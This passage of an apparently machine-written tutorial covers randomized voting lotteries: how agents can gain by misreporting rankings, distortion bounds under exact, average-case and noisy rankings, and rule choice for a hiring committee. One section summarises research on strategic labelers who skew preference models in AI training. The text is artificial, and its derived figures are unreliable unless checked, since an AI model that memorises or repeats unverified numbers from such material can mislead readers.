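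Deleting dominated alternatives before the draw would bring back the incentive to lie. In the five-agent example, deleting c leaves a with a 3/5 chance and b with 2/5. One of the two agents who rank b ≻ c ≻ a could then report c ≻ b ≻ a. Not everyone would now rank b above c, so c would stay on the list, and the chances would become 6/15 for a, 6/15 for b and 3/15 for c. The liar's favourite, b, keeps its 2/5 chance, while 1/5 moves from a, their last choice, to c, their second.

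Dominated alternatives also give agents a reason to lie together. Suppose two agents rank a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b. Both prefer a to b and c to d, but honest Borda ballots give b and d a combined 1/3 chance of winning. If each agent swaps their two middle choices, that chance halves, and a and c both become more likely to win. Both agents gain, whatever their exact utilities. According to Brandt's survey, no coalition can gain by lying together under randomized plurality when rankings have no ties.

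Randomized plurality has a different weakness, because with honest ballots it never elects a compromise that no agent ranks first. Suppose one agent values a at 10, c at 9 and b at 0, while another values b at 10, c at 9 and a at 0. Honest ballots give each an expected utility of 5, but electing c would give both 9. Gibbard proved that with three or more alternatives, an outright dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery everyone would trade for another.

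### Minorities, majority favourites and new alternatives

Randomized scoring rules are anonymous, meaning that swapping two agents' ballots changes nothing, and neutral, meaning that an alternative's name gives it no advantage. These properties do not determine how much influence a minority has. Suppose 30 percent of agents share a favourite among ten alternatives and everyone else ranks it last. That alternative wins with probability 0.3 under randomized plurality but only 0.06 under randomized Borda, less than the 0.1 it would get from a uniform draw.

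According to Heckelman's 2003 analysis, randomized Borda eliminates strategic voting over a fixed set of alternatives and breaks the tyranny of majority coalitions. The second advantage can be limited, as the figure of 0.06 shows. He also found that the lottery satisfies the axioms of ordinary Borda in a probabilistic form. For example, if everyone prefers b to c, b must have a higher chance of winning than c, but c can still win.

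A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. In the five-agent example it is a, which is the likeliest winner under randomized plurality but not under randomized Borda. Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least three agents, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than 2/m, and that randomized Copeland reaches this limit. For five agents and ten alternatives, their formulas give:

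| Lottery | Lowest chance of a Condorcet winner | Highest chance of a dominated alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized plurality | 0 | 0 |
| Randomized Borda | 0.12 | 0.178 |
| Randomized Copeland | 0.2 | 0.178 |
| 60% Copeland, 40% plurality | 0.12 | 0.107 |

The mixture in the last row matches Borda's guarantee for the Condorcet winner and has a lower worst-case chance of electing a dominated alternative. A group that cares mainly about these two guarantees should prefer it, although its winning probabilities take more work to compute from predicted rankings.

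Heckelman also names two disadvantages of randomized Borda. It may elect a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses every head-to-head vote, as c does in the example. It also strengthens the incentive to introduce new alternatives. Without c, a would win with probability 3/5 and b with 2/5. If a supporter of b then proposes c, a slightly worse copy of b, the probabilities for a, b and c become 6/15, 7/15 and 2/15, so b and its copy together have 3/5. With enough copies, a's chance would fall towards zero. Under randomized plurality, adding c changes nothing, because nobody ranks it first.

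### When a model predicts the rankings

The strategyproofness proof requires that an agent's report affect only that agent's share of the lottery. When the system fits one coefficient matrix B for everyone, each agent's report also changes the predicted preferences of other agents. An agent may then gain by lying, even with only two alternatives.

Suppose a committee must choose between candidate a, who has one more point of skill, and candidate b, who has one more point of experience. B contains one coefficient for each attribute, and agents' features play no role. In ten questions about pairs of candidates who differ by one point of skill, employees chose the more skilled candidate eight times. In nine questions about pairs who differ by one point of experience, they chose the more experienced candidate seven times. One employee still has to answer the tenth experience question. She values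 both attributes but cares more about skill, so she wants a to win.

If she answers honestly, she chooses the more experienced candidate. Employees have then chosen the higher value eight times out of ten for each attribute, so the fitted odds are 4 to 1 for both. The model predicts that every committee member prefers a with probability 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5. If she lies, the odds for experience fall to 7 to 3, and the prediction rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 7/3) = 0.63. Although she isn't on the committee, her lie therefore raises a's chance of winning by 13 percentage points under both randomized plurality and randomized Borda.

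If there were 100 answers about each attribute, in the same proportions, the same lie would raise a's chance by only 1.5 points. More data reduces one person's influence, but several employees with the same aim could still have a large effect together. Anonymity doesn't prevent this either, because it gives equal shares of the lottery to the committee members, not to the employees whose answers determine the predictions.

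Agents can also exaggerate without reversing their preferences. An agent who would honestly choose the Grand over the Park six times in ten could choose it every time, which would make the fitted difference in utility much too large. Fitting separate coefficients for each agent would confine the effect to that agent's own share of the lottery, but the agent could still gain by exaggerating.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem in AI training, where labelers compare a system's possible outputs and a preference model fitted to their comparisons guides its behaviour. They model the comparisons as two-alternative Plackett-Luce choices, with utilities linear in known features. They prove that one strategic labeler can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a labeler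 who disagrees with all the others gains influence by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility.

Their remedy is to estimate each labeler's coefficients separately and combine them with a median, allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five labelers have experience coefficients of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 3. If the last labeler exaggerates theirs to 30, the mean rises from 1.16 to 6.56, but the median stays at 0.9. Under further assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each labeler answers more questions.

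The method would be hard to use for hiring. It needs many answers from each person, which gives up most of the savings from a shared B. It also assumes that each feature can vary independently across the available choices. That isn't true of a choice between a and b, where more skill always comes with less experience. If the employee in the hiring example had the middle coefficient of 0.9, she could report 0 for experience, which would lower the median to 0.5 and improve a's chances.

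Other recent work on AI systems points to the same problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that fitting one preference model to people with different unrecorded circumstances implicitly combines their preferences by the Borda rule, which can give them a reason to misreport. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) warns that rankings of AI models by people's preferences can be manipulated.

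A hiring committee can reduce the risk by questioning employees who have no stake in the result and limiting how many answers each person gives. If it bases the final lottery on its members' own rankings, the strategyproofness proof applies to that vote, but employees can still lie earlier to keep a candidate off the shortlist. Letting any committee member restore a candidate to the shortlist would help. Randomized plurality is then the safer rule for the final vote, because members can't raise their side's combined chance by adding near-copies of a candidate they like.

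## How good the chosen outcomes are

Honest rankings can still lead to a poor choice because they leave out how strongly people feel. In the five-agent example, three agents rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank b ≻ c ≻ a. With these same rankings, b does the group the most good if the three barely care who wins and the two badly want b, but a does if the three care and the two don't.

Distortion, which Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006, measures how much a group can lose in this way. It is the highest total utility that any alternative offers, divided by the expected total utility of the rule's outcome, for whichever utilities fit the rankings and make this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that the rule's expected total is always at least half of the best possible total. Most of this research assumes that each agent's utilities are at least zero and sum to 1, so that nobody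 counts for more by using larger numbers.

Take randomized Borda in the five-agent example. Suppose the three agents who rank a first value nothing else, while the other two value all three alternatives equally, at 1/3 each. The total for a is 3 + 2/3 = 3.67, and b and c have 0.67 each. Randomized Borda elects a with probability 0.4, so the expected total is 0.4 × 3.67 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 1.87, and the ratio is 3.67/1.87 = 1.96. No other utilities that fit these rankings give a higher ratio. The same calculation for other decisions gives:

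| Decision | Chances of a, b, c | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Elect b (ordinary Borda) | 0, 1, 0 | 5.50 |
| Elect a (ordinary plurality) | 1, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| Uniform draw | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.20 |
| Randomized Borda | 0.40, 0.47, 0.13 | 1.96 |
| Randomized plurality | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 1.67 |
| Best possible lottery | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 1.58 |

Even the uniform draw, which ignores the rankings, has a better guarantee than electing either alternative for certain, because the only agents who care about the outcome may be those who wanted the one that lost.

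*Computational Aspects of Distortion* proves that the worst utilities always have a simple form, in which each agent values their top few alternatives equally and the rest at zero. Any utilities that fit a ranking are a weighted average of such patterns. The test of whether a given distortion value holds is linear in each agent's utilities, so at least one of the patterns is as bad as the average or worse. A linear program can therefore find the best lottery for a given set of rankings, and it took less than a minute on 99 percent of 7,742 real profiles. A committee could use this method to compute the last row of the table from its own ballots, but it would lose the guarantee that ranking honestly is in each member's interest.

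### The worst case with exact rankings

The distortion of a rule is the worst distortion of its decisions over all possible profiles. For randomized scoring rules, *Computational Aspects of Distortion* finds this value exactly with a quadratic program. The method numbers the alternatives from highest total utility to lowest, starting with a₁. Each agent values some set of alternatives equally and the rest at zero. In the worst case, the agent ranks higher-numbered alternatives first within each group. The set therefore determines the whole ranking, which leaves at most 2ᵐ − 2 types of agent for m alternatives, or six for three alternatives and 30 for five.

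The unknowns are the shares of agents of each type. An alternative's total utility and its chance of winning are both linear functions of these shares. The expected utility of the outcome multiplies the two, so the problem is quadratic. It is also non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the worst. A standard solver can still find the true worst case for up to five alternatives, but the researchers conjecture that no efficient method exists when there are many.

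| Rule | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best randomized scoring rule | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Randomized harmonic | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Randomized Borda | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Randomized plurality | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Randomized veto | 2.414 | 3.621 | 4.828 |
| Uniform draw | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |

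The deterministic figures come from a grid search over possible points, so a slightly better rule may lie between the grid points, but the gap is far too large for this to matter. No randomized rule can get below 1.835, 2.092 and 2.303, so the best scoring rules are within 8 percent of the limit.

Randomized plurality does badly when there is a popular compromise. Suppose there are four alternatives, and every agent splits their utility equally between a favourite and a compromise that is everyone's second choice. The favourites are spread evenly over the other three alternatives. The compromise is then worth half a unit to every agent, and each favourite is worth the same to only a third of them. Randomized plurality never elects the compromise, so its distortion is 3. With five alternatives it is 4, and both figures match the table.

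Randomized Borda can choose poorly when some agents are indifferent. With three alternatives, suppose half the agents value only a, with utility 1, and the other half value every alternative at 1/3 but happen to rank a last. The average utility is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 for a and 1/6 for each of the others. The indifferent agents' rankings offset the support for a, so a wins with probability only 1/3. The expected average utility is 1/3, half of the best possible.

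The best scoring rules compromise between the two. For three alternatives, the best points are about 0.776, 0.189 and 0.035. For five, they are about 0.665, 0.212, 0.088, 0.035 and 0. First place earns three to four times as much as second, whereas Borda gives it twice as much with three alternatives and a third more with five. The researchers found these points by treating the problem as a game. One player mixes the k-approval lotteries that make up every randomized scoring rule, and the other chooses from a list of bad cases. In each round, the researchers found the best mixture against the list, then added that mixture's worst case to the list. The upper and lower bounds came within 0.005 of each other in at most nine rounds.

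Earlier results describe how distortion grows on long lists. According to Ebadian and colleagues, it grows in proportion to:

| Rule | Growth with m alternatives |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic rule | m² |
| Randomized plurality | m√m |
| Randomized Borda | m^(5/4) |
| Randomized veto, uniform draw | m |
| Randomized harmonic | √m × log m |
| Best randomized scoring rule | √(m × log m) |
| Best randomized rule | √m |

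With enough alternatives, randomized plurality and randomized Borda have worse guarantees than a random draw that ignores the ballots, although both beat it with three to five alternatives. Growth rates leave out constant factors, which can change which rule is better when there are few alternatives. For example, the scoring rule with the best growth rate is a harmonic rule that gives every place some extra points, but with five alternatives its distortion is 3.173, worse than that of the plain harmonic rule or randomized Borda.

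Worst cases may also be rare. In experiments with synthetic preferences, Ebadian and colleagues found that randomized scoring rules almost always beat both the uniform draw and deterministic rules. But the experiments still judged each decision by the worst utilities that fit the rankings, which favours lotteries.

### The average case

*Optimal Voting* considers typical utilities instead of the worst case. It assumes that each voter draws their utilities independently from the same neutral distribution, one that treats all alternatives alike. Under these assumptions, randomized plurality gives higher expected welfare than any other randomized scoring rule. This holds whether welfare means the average utility, the geometric mean or the utility of the worst-off voter.

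The proof uses the fact that a randomized scoring rule picks a voter at random, then picks a place in that voter's ranking. The other voters' utilities for the alternative in that place don't depend on the place, because they are independent and treat the alternatives alike. Only the chosen voter's utility depends on the place, and it is highest for first place, so the rule should give all its points to first place.

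The advantage is small, however, because it comes from pleasing one voter. Suppose utilities are uniform between 0 and 1. An alternative picked without using the ballots has an expected utility of 0.5. With m alternatives, the chosen voter's favourite has an expected utility of m/(m + 1) for that voter, but still only 0.5 for everyone else. Under randomized Borda, the expected utility for the chosen voter is 2/3 for any m. An ordinary election instead combines information from every ballot. The next table shows how much of the possible improvement over a uniform draw each rule achieves, where 100 percent means always electing the alternative with the highest total utility. The figures use a normal approximation for the highest totals.

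| Rule | 100 voters, 20 alternatives | 5 voters, 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized Borda | 3% | 17% |
| Randomized plurality | 8% | 41% |
| Ordinary Borda | 98% | 95% |

The lotteries fall further behind as the group grows, because satisfying one voter raises the average utility by an amount proportional to 1/n, while the best alternative's lead over a typical one shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Ordinary Borda does so well here because its points match the expected utilities of the places in a voter's ranking, which are evenly spaced for a uniform distribution. For any other distribution, the best deterministic rule uses points that match the expected utilities under that distribution.

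In the researchers' own experiments, with 100 voters and 20 alternatives, lotteries also achieved much less of the possible improvement than deterministic rules on every distribution tested. Two sets of experiments dropped assumptions used in the proof. In the first, rankings followed a Plackett-Luce model with the same weights for every voter, so some alternatives were generally better than others. Voters were still independent but no longer neutral. Randomized plurality usually remained the best lottery. As the weights became more unequal, every ordinary rule except veto came close to the best possible result because most voters agreed on which alternatives were good.

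In the second set, the researchers placed voters and alternatives at random in a space such as a cube, and utility fell with distance. Some k-approval lotteries with k above 1 did better than randomized plurality. Suppose, for example, that three alternatives are on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1, half the voters are at 0.2 and half at 0.8, and utility is 1 minus the distance. Each voter's favourite is the nearer end, which gives the group an average utility of 0.5. Everyone's second choice is the middle, which gives an average of 0.7. Randomized plurality therefore achieves 0.5, while a random draw from one voter's top two achieves 0.6. *Optimal Voting* proves that some k-approval lottery is the best randomized scoring rule whenever the distribution treats all voters alike, even if their utilities are not independent.

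Independence and neutrality are both doubtful for a hiring committee, because members who share features tend to agree and candidates with strong records appeal to most members. The Plackett-Luce experiments suggest that general appeal does not hurt randomized plurality much compared with other lotteries, but the example on the line shows that a good compromise candidate can hurt it.

### When the rankings themselves are random

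Both tests so far assume that people rank the alternatives in the exact order of their utilities. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume instead that each voter's ranking follows a Plackett-Luce model. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 but need not sum to 1. An alternative with utility u has weight exp(βu), where β is at least 1 and the same for every voter. The number of voters tends to infinity, and the utilities are again the worst possible.

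In the units of the earlier sections, β is the largest difference in utility that an agent can have between two alternatives. A higher β makes rankings more consistent. The distortion of ordinary Borda is then at most

β × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

and the same bound holds for ordinary Copeland, which elects the alternative that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. It does not depend on the number of alternatives.

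| β | Chance of ranking an alternative worth 1 above one worth 0 | Highest possible distortion of ordinary Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4.15 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 8.01 |

With exact rankings, by contrast, neither rule has finite distortion. Suppose three agents rank a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b, and each values only their favourite. Under Borda, d gets 6 points and the others get 4 each, so d wins although no agent values it. Random rankings prevent this in a large group. Each agent values d and two other alternatives at zero, so the Plackett-Luce model ranks d above each of those two only half the time. With β = 4 and many copies of each agent, d gets an average of 3.1 points from every three agents, while a, b and c get 5.0 each.

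Noise can therefore improve the guarantee, because the share of people who rank one alternative above another now indicates how strongly they feel. This inference depends on the model. If some people rank mild preferences very consistently, the inference overstates how strongly they feel.

Rules that use only first choices benefit less. With 100 alternatives and β = 4, Alipour and Goyal show that the distortion of ordinary plurality can reach about 26. This happens when many equally good alternatives split the vote and a poor one with a few devoted supporters wins. For randomized plurality, they prove an upper bound of m × exp(β), using the fact that the best alternative always has at least a 1 in m × exp(β) chance of being drawn. The bound is probably loose, since the distortion of a uniform draw never exceeds m, but randomized plurality's distortion does approach m − 1 in some cases when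 β is large.

In one such case, there are ten alternatives, β = 10, and the voters form nine equal groups. Each group has its own favourite, worth 1 to its members and 0 to everyone else. The tenth alternative is again a compromise, worth 0.7 to every voter. Randomized plurality elects the compromise with probability only 0.047, and the distortion is 5.0. Ordinary Borda elects the compromise almost surely.

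The Borda guarantee does not hold for randomized Borda, which elects the compromise in this example with probability 0.18, for a distortion of 3.2. Randomized Borda can do worse even when everyone values the same single alternative at 1 and the rest at 0. It then elects that alternative with probability at most 2/m, however noisy the rankings are, so the distortion is at least m/2. With ten alternatives, the distortion is at least 5.

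Alipour and Goyal also point out a weakness in this test. Voters in the model respond to differences in utility, but distortion is a ratio of total utilities. If everyone values a at 0.1 and b at 0, electing b gives infinite distortion. Yet with β = 1, 47.5 percent of voters rank b first, because a difference of 0.1 hardly affects their rankings.

### Costs measured by distance

A related line of research replaces utilities with distances. Voters and alternatives are points in an unknown space, and voters prefer closer alternatives. Distortion is then the expected total distance from the voters to the rule's chosen alternative, divided by the lowest possible total. The triangle inequality limits how extreme the hidden distances can be, because a voter's distances to two alternatives can't differ by more than the distance between those alternatives.

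With exact rankings, random dictatorship, which is the same as randomized plurality, has a metric distortion of 3. Ordinary Copeland has 5, and ordinary Borda and plurality both have 2m − 1. The 3 comes from cases like one where candidate b is at 0, candidate w is at 1, and all n voters are at 0 except one, who is at 0.5 and picks w. The voters' total distance to b is 0.5. Random dictatorship elects w with probability 1/n, and the total distance to w is nearly n, so the expected total distance is about 1.5, three times that of b. No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, and no randomized rule can guarantee one below 2.11.

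In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) repeat the comparison with Plackett-Luce rankings. They make an alternative's weight a negative power of its distance from the voter, so only relative distances matter. With inverse-square weights, a voter ranks an alternative above one twice as far away 80 percent of the time. They assume voters rank independently, and the following results are for very large elections.

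| Rule | Exact rankings | Inverse-square Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3 | at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |
| Ordinary Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Ordinary Borda | 2m − 1 | bounded, whatever m is |

The order of the first two rules reverses. An alternative that a majority ranks above another has a total cost at most 1.41 times the other's. A Copeland winner either beats the lowest-cost alternative directly or beats some alternative that does, so its cost is at most 1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2 times the lowest. Random dictatorship is provably worse than this bound when there are six or more alternatives. Borda's distortion depends on the noise, and it grows in proportion to √m if weights fall with the fourth power of distance instead of the square.

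The example behind the figure for random dictatorship is weaker evidence against the rule than the growth rate suggests, because its result is partly a consequence of the Plackett-Luce formula. The example places b at 0, where nearly all the voters are, and every other alternative at 1. With 101 alternatives, one remaining voter is at 0.1, nine times closer to b than to any other alternative. But the hundred distant alternatives together have more weight than b, so the voter picks one of them with probability 0.55. This is the near-duplicate problem again. A real voter would hardly abandon a close alternative because there were a hundred identical distant ones.

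Randomized Borda does worst of all when outcomes are judged by the total distance from the voters to the winner. Suppose all the voters are very close to b, and every other alternative is at distance 1. The total distance is nearly zero if b wins, but with m ≥ 3 alternatives, randomized Borda elects a different one with probability at least 1 − 2/m. Moving the voters closer to b makes the ratio of the expected total distance to the smallest possible total arbitrarily large, so the rule has no finite metric distortion, with or without noise.

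### Choosing a rule

The tests give different results because they make different assumptions about what rankings show about voters' utilities. With exact rankings and worst-case utilities, a ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one alternative to another, so a lottery is a sensible hedge. In the average case, a high place is reliable evidence of high utility, and a lottery discards most of that evidence because it uses only one voter's ranking. With random rankings, the size of the majorities in a large electorate shows how strong preferences are, which favours rules that compare every pair of alternatives.

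The case for a lottery is strongest when a committee is choosing from three to five finalists and worries about strong feelings it can't see. The best options are then the harmonic rule and the best points listed above, which guarantee between 37 and 53 percent of the highest possible total, depending on the rule and the number of finalists. Both are randomized scoring rules, so each member still does best by ranking honestly. A group that makes many ordinary decisions and has no reason to expect extreme intensities will usually do much better with ordinary Borda. The results for random rankings also favour ordinary Borda or Copeland, but only for large electorates, because five members' rankings are too few for the noise to average out.

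Randomized Borda is not the first choice under any of the tests. The harmonic rule has a better worst case with three to five alternatives, randomized plurality has a better average case under independence and neutrality, and the guarantees for random rankings apply only to ordinary Borda.

Choosing at random, with equal chances, from the three highest-scoring alternatives keeps some of the fairness of a lottery with less loss in outcome quality. With uniform utilities and Borda points, this method achieves about 77 percent of the possible improvement for 100 voters and 20 alternatives, compared with 8 percent for randomized plurality. For five voters and ten alternatives, the figures are about 66 percent and 41 percent. However, the method lets agents gain by ranking a rival alternative low enough to push it out of the top three.

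The worst case is less encouraging. Ebadian and colleagues prove that if a rule draws the winner evenly from a list of k of the m alternatives, distortion grows at least as fast as the larger of k and m²/k². If the list always has three places, distortion grows with m², as it does for the best deterministic rule. They also give a way of choosing the list that keeps distortion within a constant factor of the larger of k and m²/(k√k). These two terms are equal when k is about m^(4/5), and distortion then also grows with m^(4/5). With 100 alternatives, m^(4/5) is about 40, which is a long list.

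If the committee's members instead rank three finalists themselves, a harmonic lottery chooses a finalist who is on average at least half as good as the best of the three. This guarantee does not account for any better candidate who missed the list.

*Optimal Voting* suggests another compromise for future research, a "temperature" that controls how random a rule is. For example, a group could raise each alternative's points to some power before making the chances proportional to them. In the three-agent example from the section on winning probabilities, the expected Borda points of A, B and C are 3.306, 3.411 and 2.283. Raising them to the tenth power changes the chances from 0.367, 0.379 and 0.254 to 0.418, 0.572 and 0.010, which nearly eliminates C but leaves A a substantial chance. However, the chances are no longer a sum of separate contributions from each agent, so the proof of strategyproofness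 and the theorem that let the system work with expected points both fail.

A group with a fitted model can also estimate its loss directly, since the model supplies utilities as well as rankings. In the three-agent example, each agent's least-liked alternative has a weight of 1 and therefore a utility of 0. The total utilities are 3.40 for A, 3.58 for B and 1.79 for C. The expected total is 3.03 under randomized plurality and 3.06 under randomized Borda, so B's total is 1.18 times the first and 1.17 times the second. These ratios are far below the worst-case figures of 2.155 and 2.000, but they depend on setting every agent's lowest utility to zero and on treating one unit of fitted utility as equally valuable to everyone.
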